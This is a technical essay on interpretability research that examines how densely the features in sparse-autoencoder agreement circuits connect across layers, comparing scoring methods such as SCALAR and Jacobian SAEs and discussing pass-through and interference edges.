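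The example illustrates the claim about density but doesn't measure how dense the links are. Fillingham and colleagues write that circuits like this one "would receive" poor scores, but they scored only GPT-2 Small and a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters. Their score also covers all the features in a pair of SAEs, so it would need some adaptation to apply to the circuit for a single behaviour. Marks and colleagues give the number of nodes, the thresholds and the faithfulness, but not the number of edges, and nobody appears to have published a count since. The edge threshold for simple agreement is twice the one for the relative clause, so redrawing the simple agreement circuit at the lower threshold could add edges but not remove any.

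Fillingham and colleagues suggest that a better SAE design would consolidate the plural-noun features into fewer, shared ones. That would work well if the features are near-duplicates, but sharing a label is only weak evidence that they are. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels a feature from Pythia-70M's layer 0 MLP "references to plural forms of nouns", though this feature may not be part of an agreement circuit. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, and the page gives no score for its accuracy. A label this broad could fit one feature that fires mostly on words for people, such as "teachers", and another that fires on any noun ending in "-s". Merging those two would remove edges but also lose a real distinction. Researchers could test for near-duplicates by checking whether the features fire on the same tokens and have similar directions.

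### How an agreement circuit changes during training

The repetition could come from the SAEs, the model or both. A later study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), found repeated plural detectors without using SAEs, which is some evidence that the repetition comes at least partly from the model. The study followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and of ten copies of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and looked for the circuit among attention heads and MLP neurons. Its main template has a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet".

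Yao and colleagues used two measures to decide whether a group of neurons matters. *Necessity* is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when they set the neurons to their average values. *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves when they give the neurons the values from the sentence with the opposite subject. A sufficiency of 100% means that changing these neurons has the same effect as changing the subject itself. For each stage of training, they ranked the neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many they needed for both measures to reach 50%.

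The models learn agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000, none of them got even 2% of the sentence pairs right, because they always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was 99% accurate, and the median for the Pythia-410M models was 96.9%. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable, ending slightly lower, but the circuit kept changing:

| Training step | Subject neurons needed in Pythia-1B | Most important attention head | Lower of its necessity and sufficiency |
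|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

During training, the number of neurons fell by more than 90%, and a different attention head began moving information about grammatical number to the end of the sentence. The neurons with the largest effects mostly worked through the layer 15 head early in training and through the layer 13 head by the end. Yao and colleagues established this by changing a neuron while holding one head's input from it fixed, and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This method tests specific connections, which have not been tested in the agreement circuits made of SAE features.

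In eight of the ten Pythia-410M models, the number of neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which the number rose sharply. One had time to recover and finished with 30 neurons, while the other finished with 255. The decline is not perfectly steady in the normal runs either, and with a stricter requirement of 70%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues have not tested an explanation for the decline, but they hypothesise that the first circuit forms by chance from whatever features are useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

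For the fully trained Pythia-1B, they reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. They chose the components partly by hand and don't present the result as the model's complete mechanism. It leaves out a second, weaker attention head, some neurons at the preposition, and the MLP of layer 0, which may be where the model first computes grammatical number.

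Ten of the 18 neurons are at the subject's position, and all ten detect plurals. Their average activation is close to −0.1 on singular nouns and between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural ones. They stay near zero on words that are not nouns. They are spread over layers 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and three of these layers have two each. The other eight neurons are at the end of the sentence. Three promote the correct verb, and five work against it. Ablating these five together increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%. These five seem to have the same role as the red nodes in the SAE circuits.

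So plural detectors recur from layer to layer in this model even when found without an SAE. Yao and colleagues also searched each layer for the direction that best controls the verb. One direction per layer was enough, but it appeared to change between layers as the MLPs added more information about grammatical number. If Pythia-70M does something similar, at least some of its repeated plural-noun features reflect the model's own computation, although separate SAEs may add further copies. The study doesn't show how densely the ten plural detectors connect to one another, because it traced connections only between neurons and attention heads.

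The circuit also supports the finding that agreement works in much the same way across the two kinds of interruption. Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, yet its sufficiency was 80% to 89% on relative clauses and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. Simple agreement again differed. Activations copied from simple sentences into longer ones had a sufficiency of only 53% to 59%, compared with 85% to 93% in the other direction. The circuit failed on one variation, where sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

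### "The keys on the cabinet"

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give another agreement example in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source software library. Their graph shows how Gemma-2-2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", where the singular "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and the verb. One feature they display seems to fire on the ends of plural noun subjects.

Unlike the graphs of Marks and colleagues, this graph explains a single prompt, so it doesn't need a set of paired sentences. The library also uses transcoders, which replace each MLP with a sparse model that predicts the MLP's output from its input. The software freezes the attention patterns and the model's other nonlinear parts at their values for that prompt, so it can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly. Because the attention patterns are frozen, however, such graphs often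 miss the features that determine them. This omission matters for a sentence whose subject and verb are four words apart.

Hanna and colleagues describe the full graph as dense and difficult to understand, and the software prunes it before displaying it. In their worked example, the settings keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for 95%. The user then labels the remaining features and combines those with similar roles into supernodes, which the interface draws as single nodes. This manual grouping produced the graph for "The keys on the cabinet".

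Marks and colleagues labelled each feature in the relative-clause circuit, then grouped the features by function. Their summary diagram shows all 56 nodes that detect noun number as one group, which hides any edges among them.

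## What "sparse" and "dense" mean for a circuit

Marks and colleagues call the agreement circuits sparse, while Fillingham and colleagues describe the features in one of them as densely connected. Both can be right, because "sparse" has at least four meanings in this research. It can mean that few features are active on each token, that a circuit has few nodes, that it has few edges between those nodes, or that the model itself has few nonzero weights. (Some researchers also train models to have sparse attention, in which each head attends only to specific tokens, as Barez and colleagues describe.)

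### Four kinds of sparsity

Each kind of sparsity can occur without the other three. An example is two layers of 100 neurons each, with a 100 × 100 weight matrix between them and a dictionary of 100 features for each layer. Up to 10,000 edges can connect the upstream features to the downstream ones. Each row of the table describes a possible case in which only one thing is sparse.

| What is sparse | Features active per token | Nodes in the circuit | Edges between the nodes | Nonzero weights |
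|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 6 of 200 | 200 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Nodes | 200 of 200 | 10 | 25 of 25 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Edges | 200 of 200 | 200 | 100 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Weights | 200 of 200 | 200 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |

When only the activations are sparse, each token activates a different handful of features, but over a whole dataset every feature matters and every upstream feature affects every downstream one. When only the nodes are sparse, all the features are active on every token, but only five in each of the two layers respond to what the experimenter varies, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Each of the five upstream features affects all five downstream ones.

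The last two rows are possible because features need not line up with neurons. A version with two neurons per layer shows how. Take the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two upstream features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If the downstream features have exactly those directions, each upstream feature affects only one of them, so four nonzero weights produce two edges. Now replace $W$ with the identity matrix, which has only two nonzero weights and leaves every vector unchanged. The upstream feature (1, 0) then contributes 0.6 to one downstream feature and −0.8 to the other, and (0, 1) contributes 0.8 and 0.6. Halving the number of weights has doubled the number of edges.

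Real models show similar mismatches. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, but one activation in four is nonzero. Li and Subramani used SAEs with a total of 425,984 features for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. Very few of these features are active on any one token, but between 10,700 and 31,100 per example had different activations on the two inputs of a pair. These features therefore received nonzero scores, and all of them were candidates for the circuit.

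In the name "sparse feature circuit", "sparse" refers to the features' activations. The circuit is made of features from a sparse autoencoder, and Marks and colleagues often shorten the name to "feature circuit". Their experiments show that such circuits can work with few nodes, but neither the name nor the experiments imply that the circuits have few edges.

Other researchers use "sparse circuit" differently. Arora and colleagues mean a circuit with far fewer nodes than the full model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* mainly measures sparsity by the number of edges, averaged over 20 simple programming tasks. Each edge is a nonzero weight, so counting edges requires no threshold. One circuit, which closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 of them play no part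 in this behaviour.

"Dense" can also describe how often a feature is active, regardless of how many edges it has. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Such a feature could still have only one edge in a circuit. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and one pair in Gemma-2-2B closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Dense features seem to reflect the model rather than a fault in SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it learned almost no dense features.

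Marks and colleagues use the other meaning in their preprint, where they call neurons "dense features". In their table of interpretability ratings, the rows marked "dense" are for neurons and those marked "sparse" are for SAE features.

### Counting edges

Interaction density is the number of edges, or connections between features in different layers, needed to reproduce a model's behaviour within some tolerance. Measuring it exactly would require testing every possible set of edges. Between two dictionaries of four features each, there are already 16 possible edges and 65,536 possible sets, so researchers use approximations.

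The simplest way to measure density is to count the edges whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold and, if the circuits differ in size, divide by the number of possible edges. But Marks and colleagues used an edge threshold of 0.04 for the circuit that continues number sequences and 0.001 for one that predicts "to" after verbs like "remember", so the two diagrams' edge counts can't be compared. A threshold also hides the combined effect of weak edges. For example, a threshold of 0.01 removes a hundred edges that each have a weight of 0.009, although together they might change the metric by 0.9.

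Another option is to count each feature's edges, which also shows whether a few features have most of them. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) does this for a model trained on data from biological cells rather than language. The experiment switched off each of 4,065 features in layer 5 and recorded which features changed in three later layers. A change counted as an edge if it was large compared with the feature's normal variation and mostly consistent. The layer 5 features had a mean of 343 edges and a median of 284, ranging from 0 to 2,138.

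The average depends on which features a study includes. An earlier study of 30 selected features found 52,116 edges, or about 1,700 per feature, five times as many. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the studies, but the features researchers select may well have unusually many edges.

### The Jacobian between two sets of features

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to measure the connections between an SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. They treat everything between the two sets of features as a single function, which decodes the upstream features into an activation, runs the MLP and encodes the result. The entry

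$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,(\text{downstream feature } i)}{\partial\,(\text{upstream feature } j)}$$

is the amount by which downstream feature $i$ changes for each unit of upstream feature $j$. If both SAEs use the TopK rule, only $k$ features are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero on a given token. With $k = 32$, that is 1,024 entries. The active entries are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues report the share of them with an absolute value above 0.01, averaged over 10 million tokens. They also use the sum of the absolute values as a penalty in training SAEs to have fewer connections.

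As with attribution patching, a slope may not predict the effect of a larger change. Farnik and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M by lowering upstream features by 1 (a typical active feature has a value of about 2.5). For 97.7% of feature pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the downstream feature almost exactly. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, most of the exceptions had a slope near zero but a large change in the downstream feature, typically because lowering the upstream feature switched it off. Slopes are therefore a good guide to connections through an MLP, but the test did not cover attention.

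The threshold is a bigger problem because the share of entries above it depends on their scale. If four entries of 0.02 all shrink to 0.008, the share above 0.01 falls from 100% to zero, although the connections are as evenly spread as before. Farnik and colleagues checked for this in their own SAEs, using measures that depend mostly on the largest entries. They found that the entries had shrunk a little, but most of the improvement was real sparsity. Comparisons between models remain difficult. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the median pair of features had an average slope of 0.0087, just below the threshold. In a pair for Pythia-410M, it was 0.0007, about 15 times smaller than the threshold.

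Slopes also leave out how active the upstream feature is. An upstream feature with a value of 20 and a slope of 0.05 contributes 1.0 to the downstream feature, while one with a value of 0.5 and a slope of 0.3 contributes only 0.15. A Jacobian between two SAEs also doesn't show whether the downstream feature affects the model's output.

### The SCALAR score

SCALAR, the score proposed by Fillingham and colleagues, measures how much the model's output changes as an experimenter removes edges. Computing it takes four steps for each pair of SAEs.

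1. **Rank the edges.** For every upstream feature $i$ and downstream feature $j$, estimate how much $i$ contributes to $j$ using integrated gradients. If $z$ is the list of upstream activation values and $f_j(z)$ is the resulting value of the downstream feature, the contribution is

$$a_{ij} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j(tz)}{\partial z_i}\,dt.$$

This is the value of feature $i$ multiplied by the average slope as all the upstream features rise together from zero to their actual values. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points. They repeat the calculation for 576 samples from the training data and rank each edge by the root mean square of its contributions.

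2. **Keep the top $n$ edges and cut the rest.** To compute a downstream feature, set every upstream feature that no longer has an edge to it to zero. Then decode what remains, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, encode the result and keep the value of that one downstream feature. Repeat this for each downstream feature that still has an edge, and set the others to zero.

3. **Compare the outputs.** Run the rest of the model from these downstream values and calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model's output,

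$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to the next token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the probability after the cuts. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Average it over token positions and prompts.

4. **Take the area under the curve.** Repeat the last two steps for many values of $n$, plot the divergence against $n$ and join the points with straight lines. The area under this curve is the *absolute* score. Dividing it by the number of possible edges gives the *relative* score. Lower scores are better.

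Unlike the faithfulness test that Marks and colleagues use, this procedure tests individual edges. It is slow because each downstream feature needs its own run through part of the model. Testing one pair of SAEs in the toy transformer on 50 prompts took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

The absolute and relative scores can disagree. Suppose pair A has four features in each dictionary and needs 8 of its 16 possible edges, while pair B has four upstream and 12 downstream features and needs 12 of its 48 possible edges. In both cases, the divergence starts at 1 with no edges, falls in a straight line to zero when all the needed edges are present, and stays there, so the area under the curve is a triangle.

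| | Edges needed | Possible edges | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 8 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Pair B | 12 | 48 | 6 | 0.125 |
| Pair A with 8 extra downstream features that never fire | 8 | 48 | 4 | 0.083 |

Pair A has the better absolute score because it needs fewer edges, but pair B has the better relative score because it needs a smaller share of its edges. The last row shows that adding useless features to pair A improves its relative score, cutting it by two thirds, without removing any connections. Fillingham and colleagues warn about this and add that the absolute score can favour small dictionaries in which almost everything is connected. They report both scores, and some of their comparisons of SAE designs give different results depending on the score. For someone reading the circuit, the absolute number of edges matters more, provided the features are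 equally informative.

### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

The score also includes divergence that has nothing to do with connections. Replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions leaves out the SAE errors, so the output differs from the full model's even with every edge in place. If this adds 0.1 to the divergence everywhere in the example, pair A's absolute score rises by 1.6, to 5.6, and pair B's rises by 4.8, to 10.8. Both relative scores rise by 0.1.

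Fillingham and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that compares the cut model with the version that has both SAEs and all the edges. The two scores can move in opposite directions. In one layer of the toy model, they trained Jacobian SAEs, which add a penalty on connections, at different penalty strengths. Going from no penalty to the strongest one raised the standard score from 157,000 to 403,000 but lowered the variant from 103,000 to 9,500, apparently because the strong penalty produced SAEs with few important connections and poor reconstructions. The variant doesn't measure reconstruction quality, so two SAEs that reconstruct almost nothing could get an excellent score.

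The area also depends mostly on circuits too large for a person to read. For the toy model, the values of $n$ run from 1 to 262,144, each about 1.4 times the one before. The area is calculated on a linear scale, so half of the curve's width lies above 131,072 edges and the first 1,024 edges take up only 0.4% of it. One pair of SAEs could therefore be much better than another at explaining the model with a few hundred edges and still have almost the same score.

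Dictionary size causes another problem when the curve stops before the total number of edges. The widest Staircase SAEs, which share features across layers, have 20 times as many possible edges as the ordinary SAEs in the toy model. Fillingham and colleagues stop both curves at 262,144 edges but still divide by the total number. In the example with reconstruction error, stopping pair B's curve at 16 edges would reduce its relative score from 0.225 to 0.158.

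The GPT-2 Small curves stop at a million edges, though even the ordinary SAEs have about 604 million possible edges. Over that range, the absolute scores for the ordinary SAEs imply an average divergence between 6 and 8. At a divergence of 6, tokens to which the full model gives high probability typically get about 1/400 of that probability in the circuit. The comparison is therefore between circuits that are still far from reproducing the model's behaviour.

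Ranking edges by their effect on the downstream feature, rather than on the output, can also inflate the score. An edge that strongly affects an unimportant feature ranks above a weaker edge to a feature that determines the next token, so the experimenter may have to keep many irrelevant edges to include the important ones. Marks and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each edge's effect on the downstream feature by that feature's effect on the metric, but the resulting edge weights apply to only one behaviour.

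### One input or all inputs

A circuit can be sparse on every input but dense across the whole dataset. Suppose each token activates one of four upstream features and one of four downstream features, and an edge connects the two. Each token then has one edge, but if every combination occurs in the data, the graph for the whole dataset has 16. Arora and colleagues allow both the nodes and the edges of a circuit to depend on the input, while an edge in a weight-sparse model is present for every input.

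How often two features are active together varies widely. Farnik and colleagues recorded every nonzero Jacobian entry over 10,000 web documents for a pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M. The median pair of features had a nonzero entry three times, but the mean was 179. The number of different edges therefore keeps growing as a study adds more text, even if the number per token stays the same.

Yin and colleagues learn one set of edges from many prompts. They average each feature's activity over all the tokens in a prompt before looking for connections, which keeps the graph small but loses information about position. Two features that are never active on the same token can still appear linked if they tend to occur in the same prompts.

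SCALAR also uses one ranking for all inputs, and the root mean square favours edges that are occasionally strong. An edge that contributes 10 on one sample in 100 scores 1.0, so it ranks above an edge that contributes 0.9 every time. With a plain average, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.9. Very rare edges are likely to be missing from the samples. If two features are active together on one sample in 10,000, there is a 94% chance that this happens in none of the 576 samples, and their edge then ranks last. Fillingham and colleagues got almost identical scores when they repeated the sampling, but the ordinary SAEs in their toy model have only 512 features. Larger dictionaries tend to have rarer features and may need many more samples.

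## Why repeated concepts connect densely across layers

When several plural-noun features in one layer connect to several in the next, the edges can have different causes. The residual stream may simply carry the concept forward, and the SAEs may divide it among more features than necessary. Unrelated features may also overlap slightly, or the model may be refining the concept from layer to layer.

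### Pass-through connections

A layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves everything else in place. A feature can therefore affect a similar feature in the next layer even if the layer between them does nothing with it. An edge that exists for this reason is a pass-through connection.

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token position, and let $g(x)$ be the sum of everything the next layer's attention and MLP add to it. After that layer, the stream is $x^+ = x + g(x)$. The upstream SAE writes $x$ as a sum of terms $f_i v_i$, plus an offset and an error. The downstream SAE computes the value of its feature $j$ as

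$$f^+_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x^+ + c_j),$$

where $e_j$ is the direction to which the encoder responds and $c_j$ is a constant. If feature $j$ is active, the ReLU has a slope of 1, so

$$\frac{\partial f^+_j}{\partial f_i} = e_j \cdot v_i + e_j \cdot G v_i,$$

where $G$ is the Jacobian of $g$. The overlap, $e_j \cdot v_i$, depends only on the two SAEs and would be the same if the layer added nothing. The rest, $e_j \cdot G v_i$, is the effect of the layer's own computation.

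In the circuits of Marks and colleagues, an edge between two residual stream features contains only the overlap. The method holds the features and errors of the attention and MLP outputs constant. Together these make up $g(x)$, so holding them constant amounts to setting $G$ to zero. The preprint's subtraction rule gives the same result in Pythia-70M, because the products it subtracts add up to $e_j \cdot G v_i$. (If the sum left out some of the nodes, such as those below the node threshold, a little of the layer's computation would remain in the edge.)

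The edge's weight can still be large if both features matter for the verb, even if the layer between them has nothing to do with grammatical number.

Edges from an MLP's output into the residual stream also measure overlap, because the model adds that output to the stream. Only edges *into* an attention or MLP output involve the layer's computation. In Pythia-70M's relative-clause circuit, the number detectors occupy 11 places, which form 15 neighbouring pairs. Five of these pairs lead into an MLP, and in the other ten, every edge between number features measures how well two directions line up.

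### Several features for one concept

Suppose each layer has three plural features. Each is a unit vector equal to 0.8 times a shared plural direction plus 0.6 times a direction of its own, and all these component directions are perpendicular to one another. If each feature's encoder uses the same direction as its decoder, any upstream feature and any downstream feature overlap by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two adjacent layers therefore have nine links, even if no computation happens between them. Six layers have five adjacent pairs and so 45 links, compared with 5 if each layer had one plural feature.

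These links easily exceed the edge threshold. Suppose the upstream feature is 2.0 higher on the patch input and each unit of the downstream feature adds 0.3 to the metric. The edge then has a weight of 2.0 × 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.384, compared with a threshold of 0.01 for the relative-clause circuit.

All nine links appear only if each pair of features is active together in at least some of the examples. The number also depends on how the two dictionaries divide the concept and on what their encoders respond to:

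| Upstream layer | Downstream layer | Links |
|---|---|---|
| One plural feature | The same feature | 1 of 1.0 |
| One plural feature | Three plural features | 3 of 0.8 |
| Three plural features | Three with different directions of their own | 9 of 0.64 |
| Three plural features | The same three | 3 of 1.0 and 6 of 0.64 |
| Three plural features | The same three, with encoders that respond only to each feature's own direction | 3 of 0.6 |

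In the fourth row, the two dictionaries match perfectly, but there are still nine links. Matching the dictionaries across layers reduces the number of links only if the encoders don't respond to what the features have in common, or if there is only one plural feature.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each feature as a pair of directions, one for the encoder and one for the decoder, and reports that the two are highly aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2. The rows with aligned directions are therefore probably closer to what happens in that model.

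Feature absorption also adds links. If the next layer's SAE has absorbed "starts with S" into features for particular words, an upstream "starts with S" feature gets a weak link to each of those features.

### How often features recur in the next layer

The example assumes that neighbouring layers contain overlapping features for the same concept. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for such features in GPT-2 Small. They recorded the activity of 24,576 features in each of 12 layers over 10 million tokens, then correlated each feature with every feature in the next layer.

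Some features are almost exact copies of each other across layers. A "panic" feature appears in six consecutive layers, and the correlation between its copies in adjacent layers is always between 0.96 and 0.99. GPT-3.5's labels for these six features vary much more than the features' activity does. One label is "instances of the word 'panic'" and another is "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Someone reading only the labels might conclude that the model was gradually generalising from a word to an idea.

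However, when Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. This measure probably overstates how many concepts disappear. If one layer has a feature for all plural nouns and the next has three narrower ones, all three may fall below 0.95 even though the residual stream still carries the concept. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next layer's SAE error and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged.

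They also used a clustering algorithm to find groups of related features across layers. Many groups are chains with one feature per layer. Others have several per layer, and in the examples shown, features in the same layer have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (the overlap of two directions, which is 1 if they are identical). The three plural features in the example above have a similarity of 0.64, so if anything they are less alike than the same-layer features in those groups.

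Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched features by direction instead of activity. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found the most similar feature in the residual stream before the layer, in the layer's MLP output and in its attention output. A feature whose only good match is in the earlier residual stream has probably passed through unchanged. If the MLP or attention output also has a good match, the layer has probably processed the feature. If only those outputs have one, the layer has probably created it.

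When Laptev and colleagues checked which of the matches were active on real text, they found that the MLPs introduced fewer new features after layer 18 and that most features in the late layers came from earlier ones. This seems to contradict the high turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in the late layers of GPT-2 Small, but the two studies used different models and different criteria. Laptev and colleagues counted a feature as coming from the earlier residual stream if its best match there was active, regardless of how similar the two were, while Balcells and colleagues required near-identical activity.

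Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the matches were causal. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed the best-matching earlier feature from the activations and checked whether the later feature switched off. This worked much better than removing a random one of the five most similar features, so a feature's links to earlier features seem to differ in strength, unlike the nine equal links in the example. Removing one match had less effect when the feature had active matches in more than one place. But the method picks only the best match in each place, so it can't show how many weaker links a feature has.

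Features that recur for the same concept also seem to work together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B if their activity across a prompt correlated above 0.9. In prompts about countries, the links formed groups for "China", "Nigeria" and so on. Most groups for specific concepts began in the first layer, while those for relations such as "capital city" were concentrated in later layers. Switching off one country's group and amplifying another's changed the model's answer to fit the second country 96% of the time. The experiment changed a group's features in all its layers at once, so it doesn't show whether the features in later layers add to the effect.

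Fillingham and colleagues provide another kind of evidence with their Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE can use the features of all earlier layers as well as its own. About 55% to 75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers. A high share is expected, because earlier features make up between half and four fifths of the dictionary in every layer after the first. Each layer tended to use its own new features more than their share of the dictionary would predict.

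### Weak links between unrelated features

Two features with unrelated meanings can still be linked, because superposition may cause their directions to overlap slightly. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's residual stream, two random unit vectors typically have an overlap of about 0.044, positive or negative. In the earlier example, replacing the overlap of 0.64 with 0.044 gives an edge weight of 0.026, which is still above the threshold of 0.01.

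Small inputs from upstream features usually don't add up to enough to activate an inactive downstream feature. But if the downstream feature is already active, its value changes with every input that overlaps its encoder direction. If 60 features are active in each of two layers, there are 3,600 pairs, and nearly all of them have a nonzero overlap.

The overlap $e_j \cdot v_i$ is a virtual weight, the fixed strength with which one feature's output direction feeds another feature's input direction. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call virtual weights "interference weights" when they exist only because the model has to compress many features into few dimensions. In their simplest case, a network learned to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature should affect only its own copy, but the trained network also had many weights between different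 features. When they trained a second network from another random seed, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other.

Olah and colleagues found that useful and interference weights overlapped in size in a more complex toy network, which compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. Removing the small weights would therefore not solve the problem there.

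Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. They calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, MLP features and possible next tokens. There are about 331 million of these weights, although the model has only 2.9 million parameters. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make the predictions worse.

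Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's output raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The loss at the end of training was about 3.3. In a sample of weights tested individually, removing nearly any of those with the largest effects raised the loss, while removing those with smaller effects sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

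Even so, the model remained dense. Almost half of the sampled weights helped on average, though many helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total benefit when measured one weight at a time. That is nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that a different choice of units would make the connections sparser.

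Interference is probably a smaller problem in a circuit for one behaviour than in a map of all virtual weights. Many virtual weights connect features that are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Anthropic researchers found that many went unused across millions of tokens. A circuit like the one for agreement excludes such weights because it contains only features that affect the same sentences. Features that are active together can still interfere, which could add weak positive and negative edges.

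### Is the density an artefact of separate dictionaries?

Fillingham and colleagues argue that training a separate SAE for each layer creates spurious connections. One layer's SAE may represent a concept that the next one omits, splits or absorbs, and the resulting edges are "artifacts of the SAE training process". Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The residual stream carries the same concept through several layers.
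2. Separately trained SAEs describe that concept differently in each layer.
3. The extra edges therefore come from the SAEs and not from interactions in the model.
4. SAEs that described the concept consistently would produce sparser circuits.

The "panic" chain is good evidence that concepts can persist across layers. But a concept can change as it persists, as grammatical number seems to do in the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found without SAEs.

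Separately trained SAEs can learn different features, and even two SAEs for the same layer often do. But in the study by Balcells and colleagues, the SAEs' features for "panic" matched almost perfectly, though their training didn't reward a match. Frequent, clear-cut features tend to be more stable, and plural nouns are frequent, so their features may be more consistent than most. Without a direct comparison of the plural-noun features, it's hard to say how much separate training adds to the density of the links.

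The third step confuses dependence between features with computation by the layer. Raising the upstream feature of a pass-through edge does raise the downstream one, as the removal experiments of Laptev and colleagues suggest, but the layer does no computation to link them. A diagram with 45 such edges correctly shows how the features depend on one another, but it makes a single plural signal carried across layers look like 45 separate interactions.

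An overlap edge can also lead to a more specific feature instead of a copy. Suppose a downstream feature detects plural *subjects*. Its encoder gives a weight of 0.7 to a plural direction and 0.7 to a subject direction, and its constant is −1. If both directions have a strength of 1, the feature's value is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If only one is present, the sum is −0.3 and the feature stays off. The edge from an upstream plural feature to this one has an overlap of 0.7, close to the 0.64 between near-duplicates. Balcells and colleagues found similar combinations in GPT-2 Small. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 was almost never active unless two features in layer 1 were active too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia.

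The last step of this argument is the weakest because two layers can share exactly the same features and still have nine links, as the table of plural features shows. The number of links depends on how many overlapping features each layer has for the concept, and a single SAE can split a concept on its own. Some density also appears without SAEs. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects a token directly to a possible next token, and the ten plural-detecting neurons that Yao and colleagues found are spread over seven layers. Sharing a dictionary between layers could still reduce the number of links, but it would not remove these other causes.

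### Evidence that models refine concepts

If a model builds up a concept over several layers, a circuit with one feature for the whole process would hide real steps. Two findings suggest that this happens. In Marks and colleagues' circuit for continuing number sequences, early features detect specific tokens such as "3", while later ones represent the number more generally and also respond to "iii" and "Three". Balcells and colleagues found a feature in layer 2 that responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and one in layer 4 that specialises in court evidence. The word is the same in all these contexts, so the model needs attention to earlier words to tell them apart.

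In 2023, researchers tried to describe such steps by fitting sparse linear maps from the features before an MLP in Pythia-70M to the features in its output. One output feature was roughly the sum of 0.26 times a feature for "former", 0.23 times one for "old", and 0.10 times one for "young". From layer 2 on, a linear map predicted at least 96% of output features almost as well as a small nonlinear network did, though the cut-off for "almost as well" was arbitrary. The maps were fitted to correlations, so they don't establish causes. Still, a simple link between features can represent more than copying, since this map combines features for three adjectives into one broader feature.

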